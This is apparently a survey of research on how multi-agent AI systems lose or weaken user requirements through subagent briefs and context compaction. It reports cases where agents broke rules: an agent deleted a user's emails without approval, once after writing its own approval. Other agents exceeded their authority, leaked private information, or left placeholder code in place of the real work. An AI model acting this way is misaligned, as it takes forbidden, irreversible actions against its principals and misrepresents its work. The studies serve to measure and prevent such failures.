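In compliance review, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the missing name. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four of 18, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven and GPT-OSS-120B in eight.

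Each model made six compliance builds, so Opus 5 and Kimi K3 made 12 of the 18 unaffected ones. Much of the gap could therefore reflect better models rather than better briefs. The difference is smaller between two builds by Opus 4.8. The one described earlier, whose subagent never learned the field name, scored 0.37, and another, whose brief told the subagent to "base64-decode its file data", scored 0.50. This is only one pair, and scores vary between repeated builds.

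The rate of 9.9% is a lower bound. If the orchestrator sent the field name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit recorded an implementation error instead of a hand-off loss. Based on the published figures, this could have happened in at most eight builds. Two failed to read uploaded files although a message had contained the field name, and six failed on the response format through implementation errors. If all eight were late deliveries, the rate would rise to 12.7%.

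Harmless omissions are harder to estimate because the audit starts from failed builds. It misses cases where the brief left out the name but the subagent found or guessed it anyway.

The developers also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by the models' own companies. In these tools, the agent that wrote the code could read the contract directly in a file called context.json. The agent read the uploaded files in all 54 builds that had them. In the standard set-up, the same three models had eight hand-off losses in 54 builds. The only contract failures in the companies' tools were in two invoice-checking builds, where the agent never asked the user for the response fields.

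This comparison changes several things at once. The contract was in a file instead of the orchestrator's instructions, Claude Code used about 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens, and each company tunes its models to its own tool. The comparison shows that the models could use the field name when they were given it, but it does not separate the benefit of the file from that of using one agent.

Opus 5 never lost the field name, but when the orchestrator had an optional stage for testing and improving its own build, the model scored lower in the standard set-up than in Claude Code (44.7% against 59.1%). The developers suspect from this gap that orchestrators lose other context as well. They may well be right, but the gap is weak evidence, because without that stage Opus 5 scored higher in the standard set-up (55.7% against 51.7%).

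### Work that starts before the brief is complete

Late delivery can be an ordinary software fault. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a user's report about PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. The software added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent found no task. Because the message was in the history afterwards, a retention measure that ignores the order of events would count this requirement as delivered.

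An agent can cause a similar fault by delegating too early. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with its own tools and memory. In one software task, an agent asked the testing agent to change a file on a branch (a separate line of work on the code). The testing agent failed because the branch did not exist yet. The first agent then created the branch but never repeated the request. In another task, the developer agent wrote a checklist that the testing agent was supposed to write, then delegated the same step. The testing agent failed because the file already existed.

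From cases like these, the benchmark's developers derive five conditions for a successful delegation:

1. The agent chooses the right specialist.
2. It delegates at the right point in the workflow.
3. It makes sure that everything the specialist's work depends on is already in place.
4. It passes on the exact content, identifiers and context that the specialist needs.
5. It retries or repairs the handoff if the first attempt fails because of a missing dependency.

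Only the fourth condition concerns the contents of the brief. The request to the testing agent would still have failed even if it had named the right file, branch and change.

The fifth condition matters because producers sometimes notice that something is missing. In one task, an agent had to write an article for the company's knowledge base but had not received the text. It asked for the content, but the process that had delegated the task ended without supplying it. Giving producers a way to ask questions therefore helps only if the orchestrator is still running and answers. The result can be worse when an agent does not ask. In a different task, a developer agent created a file with a placeholder comment instead of fetching the database code it needed from the company's drive.

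The benchmark does not count these faults, but it does show that long workflows tend to break near the end. In three-stage tasks, 77.3% of runs completed the first stage correctly, 61.4% completed the first two and 24.5% completed all three. Only about 40% of the runs that completed the first two stages also completed the third.

The last stage often includes a handoff to another department, but it also includes emails and calendar entries, where agents made errors too. In one run, the agent tried to create a meeting using an email address instead of the calendar's identifier, received an error message and moved on. Faulty delegation therefore accounts for an unknown part of the fall.

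### When the orchestrator changes the question

An altered request can be harder to notice than an incomplete one, because nothing is missing for the producer to ask about. *Lost in Delegation* gives an example from a test that asks for the release years of five titles at a time, all of them books. GPT-5, as the orchestrator, had to find the year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. It told a search agent, the producer here, to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The search agent replied 2015, which was correct for the brief it received but wrong for the original request.

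The request left room for this mistake. As quoted in the study, it asks for "the release year for each of the following" and then lists the titles, apparently without calling them books. The orchestrator had to infer the kind of work, and the book came out after GPT-5's training data ends. The full list could have helped correct the guess, since all its titles were books, but the producer received only one title with the orchestrator's guess attached.

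Even direct evidence did not always help. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel, but GPT-5 asked for the year of the most notable film of that title. The producer came across the correct book three times in its search results yet guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

The study had a language model compare each delegated query with the original request and list every added detail. GPT-5 added the most. When it had to delegate every item, it specified the kind of work in up to 98% of its queries about older books. Delegated queries contained additions more often than a single agent's search queries did.

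The table shows how often the added kind of work was correct and how accurate the final answers were. "Older" books came out between 2014 and 2019, before the models' training cutoff, and "new" books came out in 2026. In the delegation columns, the orchestrator had to delegate every item.

| Model | Correct additions, older books: alone / delegating | Correct additions, new books: alone / delegating | Correct answers, new books: alone / delegating |
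|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% / 93% | 63% / 6% | 91% / 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% / 58% | 28% / 21% | 85% / 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% / 69% | no figure / 22% | 70% / 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 64% | 0% / 0% | 90% / 81% |

The orchestrators' additions were mostly right for older books, but in every model at least three-quarters of the additions for new books were wrong. Adding details therefore helps a producer find a familiar title but makes it look for the wrong work when the title is unfamiliar.

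Claude's last two columns suggest that wrong additions do less harm when a single agent does the work, because it still has the original request. When Claude worked alone, none of its additions for new books was correct, but it still answered 90% of the questions correctly. A single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel can check the request and correct itself, while a producer has only the brief.

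The percentages need some caution. They are shares of the additions, not of all queries, so a figure of 0% may rest on a handful of cases. The new books appeared in only 20 prompts. The study reports a human check of the automatic judge that identified repeated searches, but not of the one that identified additions. The models all date from 2025, and the orchestrator and the producer were always the same model.

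### How much of the damage comes from altered queries

*Lost in Delegation* compared single agents with orchestrators that either had to delegate or could choose whether to. It tested them on four kinds of facts: books, ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and launch years of products. Testing four models on older and newer facts of each kind gave 32 comparisons for each form of delegation. Compulsory delegation was less accurate than a single agent in 21 comparisons and more accurate in 10. Optional delegation was less accurate in 22 and more accurate in 7.

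Compulsory delegation matched single agents on older facts, where both averaged 77%, but did worse on newer facts, averaging 66% against 75% for single agents. This fits the results for additions, since an orchestrator is more likely to guess wrongly about things it has never encountered.

Altered queries can't explain all of the fall in accuracy. The largest fall was on questions about economic growth in 2025, where GPT-5 answered 89% correctly when working alone and 35% when it had to delegate. Those questions name a country and a year, so they leave little room for confusing one item with another. Information was also lost on the way back, as in the World Bank case described earlier. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation.

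The study tested a remedy for this, an instruction to report every inaccessible page. When delegation was compulsory, GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates rose from 35% to 44%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 73% to 64%. Reporting a failed page is evidently not enough if the orchestrator does not use the report well.

A rule against adding anything to the request would also block useful additions. In one case, the orchestrator correctly added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the producer find the right book. A narrower rule might require the orchestrator to label its guesses and include the original wording. The study did not test this narrower rule.

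*The Night We Met* also illustrates the earlier point that a distorted requirement may do more harm than a missing one. A producer searching for the title without being told the kind of work might have found the book, the song or both. Once the brief specified a song, an answer about the book was very unlikely.

### How often briefs are at fault

Incomplete briefs look much less common in a study of parallel coding agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex (using GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3) on 354 programming tasks. Each agent did every task once alone and once with the option of starting subagents. Two annotators independently compared each of the 1,062 runs in which subagents were available with the same agent's run on the same task without them. They found 804 instances of failure in 650 runs and sorted them into 28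 patterns.

Incomplete briefs accounted for 23 instances (2.9%). In one, a subagent had to rebuild a software package, and the specification required the package to export its descriptive data. The brief did not mention the export list, and the subagent left it unchanged. The package still passed every test, so the test results would not have revealed the omission.

The percentages from the two studies divide by different things, as the table shows.

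| Study | What the percentage divides by | Faulty briefs |
|---|---|---|
| *AppSci-Bench* | All builds | 29 of 292 (9.9%) |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Builds that had to read an uploaded file | 29 of 126 (23.0%) |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Contract failures | 29 of 54 (53.7%) |
| Li and colleagues | Instances of any failure pattern | 23 of 804 (2.9%) |
| Li and colleagues | All annotated runs | at most 23 of 1,062 (2.2%) |

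The share of failures attributed to incomplete briefs depends on how many other failures the researchers count. Li and colleagues included every kind of failure that can occur when agents work in parallel. In 120 instances, one agent overwrote files that another was supposed to deliver, and in 128, a subagent stopped before finishing. If developers prevented all the overwriting, incomplete briefs would make up a larger share of the remaining failures without becoming more common. *AppSci-Bench* counted only contract failures in its total of 54, so the handoff was bound to appear more important there.

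The two closest figures, 9.9% of builds and 2.2% of runs, still differ for several reasons. *AppSci-Bench* sent all programming through a subagent, whereas the agents in the other study could write code themselves and chose what to delegate. The models that Li and colleagues used include Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the only two that never lost the field name. Detection also differed, because a program searched every build for one known string, while annotators had to notice that something was missing from long records of work and had little reason to look when a package passed its tests.

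Requirements can also go unmet for reasons other than an incomplete brief. In 16 instances, the main agent left part of the work unassigned. One reconstruction had separate subagents for parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client, but none for the core module, and the result passed none of the official tests. In five instances, subagents wrote connected components without an agreed interface. One subagent's code returned file permissions as a number, while another's tests expected text such as "755". In one further instance, information was lost in a handoff. Together with the 23 incomplete briefs, these make 45 instances, or 5.6% of the total.

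A longer brief does not ensure that the subagent does the task. Claude Code once combined up to 60 findings from each of several investigations into an 80,000-character brief. The subagent that received it repeated the investigations instead of writing the program, and the run ended before it had produced the required file.

### What MAST counts as a specification failure

Papers on delegation often cite MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories, and its data consist of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks. *LumiMAS* (2025), a proposal for monitoring such systems, calls one of the categories "specification issues". Most of this category concerns problems other than a specification failing to reach the agent that needed it,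 though the name is easy to misread that way.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that investigate faults, puts 44.2% of failures in this category, which it calls "system design issues". Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8 points, failing to recognise that the task was complete for 12.4, losing conversation history for 2.8, and disobeying an assigned role for 1.5. By subtraction, the remaining 15.7 points belong to the fifth mode, needless repetition of steps. None of these modes is specific to requirements that an orchestrator left out of a brief.

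The closest match in *LumiMAS* is "information withholding", a failure to share critical data with other agents, but the paper lists it under a different category, "inter-agent misalignment". Suppose the orchestrator omits the council's word limit and the producer writes 900 words. Annotators could put this event in either category. One who compares the brief with the council's request could record a disobeyed task specification, and one who sees that the limit is missing from the brief could record withheld information.

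Altered requests raise the same difficulty. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy for agents with separate principals and private information, lists "scope distortion" as a delegation fault and gives "disobey task specification" as the nearest mode in MAST. Under that label, the search agent that found the year of the song would seem to be at fault, although it did what its brief asked. The paper also notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's modes, including lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent has its own context.

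## Which kinds of requirement summaries drop

An orchestrator usually still has the whole request when it writes a brief. But the record of the work is often too long to pass on or keep, so a model has to summarise it. The summary either goes to another agent (a handoff) or replaces an agent's own working history so that the work fits into the context window again (compaction).

Compaction summaries are meant to help the agent continue its work, which favours some contents over others. In its standard compaction prompt, Anthropic asks the model to provide continuity and to write down "the state, next steps, learnings etc." Suppose an agent has read half of the council's spreadsheet when its context fills up. To continue, it needs to know that it is writing a briefing, which routes it has covered and what the totals are so far. It can take the next step without remembering the ban on drivers'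 names. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the model keeps what it needs to continue, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly.

The difference is larger when the agent has access to files, because it can reopen the spreadsheet if the summary omits a passenger total. If the council stated the ban only once, in the conversation, it may not be recorded anywhere else.

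### Facts outlast the rules about their use

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested handoffs in 36 short scenarios from fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each scenario contains facts that the next agent needs, sensitive information that it does not need, and remarks on how agents may use what they know. The 72 remarks are of four kinds:

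- limits on the audience ("for the coordinator only")
- bans on disclosure ("do not include in the final report")
- claims of ownership ("Alex told me this privately")
- hedges ("not confirmed")

A judge model gave each remark 1 point if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 for a paraphrase, 0.35 for a weakened version and 0 if it was absent. A handoff's survival score is its average across the remarks. The judge scored the necessary facts on the same scale. Its accuracy was 92% on 100 items that people had also labelled.

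| Model | Rules, no word limit | Rules, 40 words | Rules, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The paper's headline result, a fall from about 0.80 to 0.57 under the 25-word limit, is closest to DeepSeek's row. The other two models started higher but showed the same pattern. Under the tightest limit, 25% to 39% of the rules disappeared completely, while scores for facts stayed near the maximum.

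The 25-word limit alone did not force this loss, because the transcripts averaged only 29 words. GPT-5-mini still shortened them by 45% on average and DeepSeek by 64%, perhaps because the instructions also required the handoff to be a single sentence.

Under the 25-word limit, audience limits and disclosure bans scored higher than hedges and ownership claims. Audience limits scored 0.81 with GPT-5-mini and 0.82 with DeepSeek, disclosure bans 0.87 and 0.68, hedges 0.48 and 0.38, and ownership claims 0.29 and 0.08. A hedge qualifies a fact and is hardly a requirement, and an ownership claim only implies one, so the average for all four kinds of remark overstates how often summaries drop a plainly worded ban.

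The artificial scenarios do not seem to have exaggerated the problem. Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 records from PrivacyLens, a privacy test that other researchers had written. Open-ended summaries kept 47% of the rules and short ones kept 28%, while both kept at least 95% of the facts.

A direct test counted against the explanation that models lose rules because they treat them as framing, and treat times and names as substance. If that were the cause, a clearer label should help, but changing the label on the same text from "context" to "instructions" moved survival by only about 0.07 in either direction. This result does not contradict the hypothesis of Salle and colleagues, since a model can recognise an instruction and still not need it for the next step.

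### One sentence in a long history

Compaction shortens text far more than these handoffs did. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment modelled on a reported incident in which an assistant deleted a user's emails. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When its history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or a similar phrase, but never approved a deletion.

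The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The 100 sessions after compaction came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they were not independent trials. The summary kept the condition in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the condition.

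Restating the condition in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of these 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool. The reminder may not have fully corrected what the summaries had changed. In one published session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

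For a broader test, the researchers wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial" and an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They call these rules side constraints because removing one changes which behaviour is acceptable but not the main task. They put one rule at a time into the first user message of a long history and checked whether it was still in the summary. The table shows some of the methods they compared. Pi, the prompt that the agent software OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences, which Anthropic's prompt lacks.

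| Method | Tool-using agent | Research agent | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

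Average retention was 17%, which matches the simple mean over all eight methods and three kinds of history. Results ranged from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. It includes two methods that don't summarize with a language model and kept almost nothing. It also includes GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on longer histories of 220,000 tokens and averaged about 50%. The Pi prompt's constraints section helped when agents used tools or did research, but not in ordinary chats.

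Summaries dropped many more requirements from longer histories because they stayed between about 300 and 860 tokens whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In the tool-using histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000.

Retention also depended on where the rule appeared. With the same model and prompt, it rose from 36% for a rule in the first message to 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message before compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rule's distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. Halving the history supports their explanation, since it raised retention for rules at the beginning and in the middle but made almost no difference to those at the end. The low retention of early rules is a problem for delegated work,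 where the principal usually states the requirements first.

Stronger wording helped moderately. Placing "This is an important constraint:" before the rule raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% with Anthropic's prompt, and from 24.4% to 38.3% with Pi. Also adding "For the rest of this session" changed little. Repeating a rule helped most over the first ten or so repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around 30.

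Summaries tended to keep preferences between equally good answers most often, and kept instructions on how to reach an answer least often. Each kind of rule had only three examples, so this ranking is tentative.

### What coding sessions keep

Salle and colleagues studied 44 recorded sessions of people using Claude Code, a coding agent, in ordinary use. They had a model extract every explicit constraint that users had given and that was still in force before a compaction, which produced 269 constraints. A judge model then checked whether the next summary stated or clearly implied each one.

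The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They kept 93.8% of feature requirements, which specify what to build, such as a warning the program should show under a certain condition. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

With a second judge from another company, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and the order of process instructions and scope exclusions was reversed. Only 39 constraints were process instructions, so it is best to treat the two kinds as equally likely to be lost. If this pattern holds, the council's three-field table would probably survive a compaction, while the approval step and the ban on names would be more likely to be lost.

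The same study tracked rules through repeated compactions in ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The request gives three rules once: do not copy the original, do not use the internet and write an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt had an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, the first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, and nothing restated a rule once it had disappeared.

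About 36% of the rules were left after ten compactions. If every compaction had preserved 69% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, the earlier formula for successive handoffs would predict less than 3%. A likely reason for the slower loss is that the average combines models that keep most rules with models that lose nearly all of them at once.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

Both figures measure whether a summary still contains a user's constraint, but *Lost in Context Compaction* and the coding sessions differ in almost every other way.

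Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a constraint. More than a third of the 269 constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which describe the task itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues defined constraints to exclude these. If only process instructions and scope exclusions count, retention in the coding sessions falls from 81% to about 64%, still far above 17%.

The position of the rules in the conversation widens the gap. The inserted rules were in the first user message, the worst position, with up to hundreds of user messages after it. People in real sessions add constraints as they go, so some of theirs came shortly before the compaction.

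The surrounding text also differed. Most of the long histories were made by joining separate conversations on similar topics, and an inserted rule about metric units had no connection with them. In a real session, a constraint usually concerns the code the agent is working on, so the agent may repeat it or write it into its plans. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in the problem reports coding agents were working on, and no method retained more than 28.6% of them.

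The model that writes the summary may matter most. Smaller open models wrote most of the summaries behind the 17%, whereas the coding sessions used Claude Code. In ProgramBench, every model had the same prompt and the same rules in the same position, but Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per summary, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. The GPT models compacted more often, which lowers their averages, but their first summaries already dropped more than one of the three rules.

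*Governance Decay* (2026) supports this more directly, because it varied both the model that wrote the summary and the model that acted on it. Every agent broke its rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude did. GLM broke rules in 53% of runs when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, so the low rates with GLM had come from its summaries. The bad results with Claude's summaries are also a reason not to rank models by the coding sessions alone.

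No study varied all these conditions separately, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown. A team that runs its own agents would learn more from a test with its own model, prompt and typical history than from either average.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then behaves differently. *Lost in Context Compaction* therefore also gave the agent a choice between two answers, one of which complied with the rule, and calculated what it calls effective retention. In the letters of the earlier formula,

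*effective retention* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here *p* is compliance after compaction, *b* is compliance when the agent has a full history that never contained the rule, and *a* is compliance when the rule comes directly after the summary. This is the earlier formula, *p* = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*, solved for *t*. It uses the agent's behaviour, rather than the text, to estimate the share of rules that got through.

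For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt and tool-using histories, *p* was 60.7%, *b* 46.1% and *a* 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore about 28%, although the judge found the rule in 36% of the summaries. Small values of effective retention may not reflect retained rules, because *b* comes from full histories and shortening a history can change an agent's answers even when no rule is involved. For example, keeping only the last five turns of these histories preserved 0.4% of the rules but had an effective retention of 4.6%.

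Agents follow rules less reliably when the history is long, even without compaction. When the agent had the full history, with the rule in the first message, it complied only 65.1% of the time. Part of the gap between 65.1% and 98.4% is therefore due to the rule being far back in the text.

Other experiments separate the loss of rules from shortening as such. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents with a full history never exceeded their authority, and neither did agents with a summary that kept the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, they did so in 87% of cases. *Governance Decay* likewise reports no violations with the full history and 30% after one compaction. Agents broke none of the rules that survived in 90 summaries, but 38% of those missing from 315. (These last two counts also include summaries made under deliberate attack.)

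The effect was much weaker in the work that Salle and colleagues studied. Among constraints that became relevant again, coding agents violated 7 of the 24 that summaries had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that summaries had kept (19%). In ProgramBench, agents broke rules in 0.6% of cases after a summary had dropped them and in 0.3% after a summary had kept them. Both differences could be due to chance.

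These results are compatible because the two experiments with high violation rates gave agents an opportunity to do what the rule forbade, whereas half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never came up again. With the 126 naturally occurring constraints, agents still chose the compliant answer 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, so *b* in the formula was high. Their earlier work had followed the constraints, which may have made compliance the obvious way to continue.

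Whether an agent discloses private information depends strongly on the wording of the rule it receives. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents a handoff containing a private fact, varied only the rule about it, and counted how many of 48 outputs disclosed the fact.

| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
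| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not disclose the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Information leaked in 38% to 73% of cases when the instruction was vague advice, but in less than 15% under every wording that mentioned disclosure or confidentiality. These figures cover only exact phrases and listed synonyms. A second detector that also recognised paraphrases found more leaks, but the largest drop in leakage was still between "use discretion", which had little effect, and the polite request.

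Measuring leakage can also miss the loss of a rule. In a chain of three handoffs where each agent recalled only part of the previous message, rule survival fell by a further 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. Leakage did not rise steadily, because some later handoffs dropped the private fact along with the rule.

Removing the handoff does not solve the problem either. When a single agent received the original transcript with all its rules, GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. With a handoff that stated the rule explicitly, GPT-5-mini leaked in two cases and DeepSeek in one. A short handoff can therefore protect information better than the full transcript if it turns a passing remark into a clear instruction. This advantage may be small for the most capable systems, since a stronger model leaked in one of 48 cases when it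 worked from the transcript.

### Keeping rules apart from the summary

Telling the summarising model to preserve constraints greatly improved retention in the ordinary chats, where it had been lowest, but the summaries still dropped most constraints. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a separate extractor. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads every user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. After a compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary. The list retained 90.3% of the rules in chats, 93.7% in tool-using histories and 95.1% in research histories. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The rules don't have to compete for space in the summary, because the extractor reads one message at a time and the summarising model never rewrites the list.

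The extractor would need changes for delegated tasks. Its prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task, including local formatting requests, so it would probably skip the council's word limit and table. Summaries tend to keep such requirements, but without them an orchestrator could not use the extractor's list as a complete specification. The extractor would also have to read the principal's request instead of the producer's brief.

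*Facts Without Rules* tested a stricter format for private information. Each fact in the handoff carries a list of permitted audiences, and the receiving agent may mention the fact only to those audiences. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 cases, and Qwen3 leaked in four. With the permissions reversed, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 cases, about as often as with no rule. Misspelling the name of the field led to 23, 18 and 14 leaks.

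The protection therefore depends on correct entries, and the researchers had prepared these by hand from the answer key. When 5% of the labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek three times. With 30% wrong, they leaked 11 and 15 times, and they also completed fewer tasks because some errors withheld facts they needed. The format has not proved better than a clear sentence, either. In the same test, handoffs with an explicit written rule leaked in none, one and one of 48 cases. Its practical advantage is that software can check a field more easily than a sentence. (Signed lists of requirements belong to a later section.)

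Deleting forbidden phrases from the handoff stopped every exact disclosure in 288 outputs per model, but some outputs still revealed the subject. One replaced "lost their job" with an instruction not to share the person's "employment status".

### The kinds ranked by loss

Most of this evidence concerns compaction, where the same agent continues from a summary instead of its full history. It is only indirect evidence about delegation, because an orchestrator writing a brief usually still has the request and is writing for an agent with a different job, so it may keep different requirements. But compaction can also affect delegation directly. If an orchestrator's history is compacted before it writes its briefs, a rule missing from the summary will probably be missing from every later brief.

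The table ranks the kinds roughly by measured loss. Percentages from *Facts Without Rules* are the part of the survival score lost under the 25-word limit, for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Those from Salle and colleagues are shares of dropped constraints. Because the two studies measure loss differently, small differences between their percentages mean little. The ranking leaves out *Lost in Context Compaction* because its conditions were much harsher, but process instructions were also the kind most vulnerable to loss there.

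| Kind | Example from the council's task | Measured loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the next agent needs | Passenger totals | 0–3% | *Facts Without Rules* |
| Features of the output | A table with three fields | 6% | Salle and colleagues |
| Limits on the audience | "For the transport committee only" | 19% | *Facts Without Rules* |
| Bans on disclosure | No drivers' names | 14–33% | *Facts Without Rules* |
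| Instructions on how to work | Approval before publication | 36% | Salle and colleagues |
| Limits on scope | Leave the spreadsheet unchanged | 37% | Salle and colleagues |
| Rules on permitted sources and methods, stated once | Only the attached figures | 31% after one compaction, 64% after ten | Salle and colleagues |
| Hedges | "The March figures are provisional" | 52–63% | *Facts Without Rules* |
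| Claims of ownership | "The depot manager told us this privately" | 72–93% | *Facts Without Rules* |

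## Requirements that arrive but no longer bind

A summary can mention a requirement without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Sun and colleagues, gives the example of a handoff that calls a missing security approval "a formality". The next agent can read that the approval is outstanding, and a search for "approval" would count the requirement as retained, but the agent no longer has a reason to wait for it.

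Writers of technical standards have long marked this difference with fixed words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets the reader depart from the requirement for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks an item as optional. Calling an approval a formality turns a MUST into something weaker than a SHOULD, because the reader can then skip the approval without weighing the consequences.

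Language models may depend on such words more than people do. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences expressed obligations. GPT-4o classified 2% of everyday sentences as obligations, and 98% once they contained a word such as "must". It recognised only 6% of sentences about real duties that lacked such a word. These are older models, and they only classified sentences, so the test does not show whether they would have obeyed them. Still, the result is consistent with the privacy rules in the previous section, where "use discretion" protected far less than an explicit ban.

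Strong wording does not always make a requirement binding. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue that a rule has "operational force" only if it is available when an agent acts, it is attached to the authority behind the action, the action's effects can be checked against it, and the reason the action was allowed can be reconstructed afterwards. In one of their illustrations, a ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which is still a firm instruction but permits the deletions that were banned.

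### Four fields of a binding condition

Sun and colleagues study blockers, which are conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them. They describe each blocker with four fields. The table shows these fields for the council's rule that it must approve the bus briefing before publication.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the agent may proceed | Publication is blocked |
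| Prerequisite | What is missing | Approval of the final text |
| Responsible authority | Who can supply it | The council's transport committee |
| Fallback | What to do in the meantime | Save a draft and request approval |

A handoff that reads "the transport committee has not approved the text yet" includes the prerequisite and the authority, but the next agent still has to infer that it must not publish and work out what to do instead.

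### The experiment

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes, 216 for each of six model configurations. The episodes use invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, sharing documents outside the company or changing an audit log. Each task has a goal, an unresolved blocker and a fixed list of possible actions.

A reviewer first reads the full context and identifies the restriction. It did so correctly in every episode, so what happened later cannot be explained by the reviewer missing the restriction. A generator then writes the handoff, and an executor chooses an action. The executor sees the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the full policy or the hidden record of approvals. Permissions are the same in every version of a task, so nothing that happens between review and action justifies lifting the restriction.

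Sun and colleagues measure three things:

- Preservation: the handoff still presents an active blocker, keeps what the agent needs to respect it, and does not reduce it to a caveat or a later check.
- Deactivation: the handoff fails the test for preservation and shows signs of weakening, such as a missing stop status or fallback.
- Forbidden action: the executor chooses the action that the blocker prohibits.

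The first two describe the text and the third describes behaviour. Only two episodes counted as neither preserved nor deactivated. In 336 control episodes, where the handoff stated the blocker directly, the blocker was always preserved and no executor took the forbidden action.

### Five ways to weaken a blocker

The other episodes put pressure on the handoff through five kinds of transformation.

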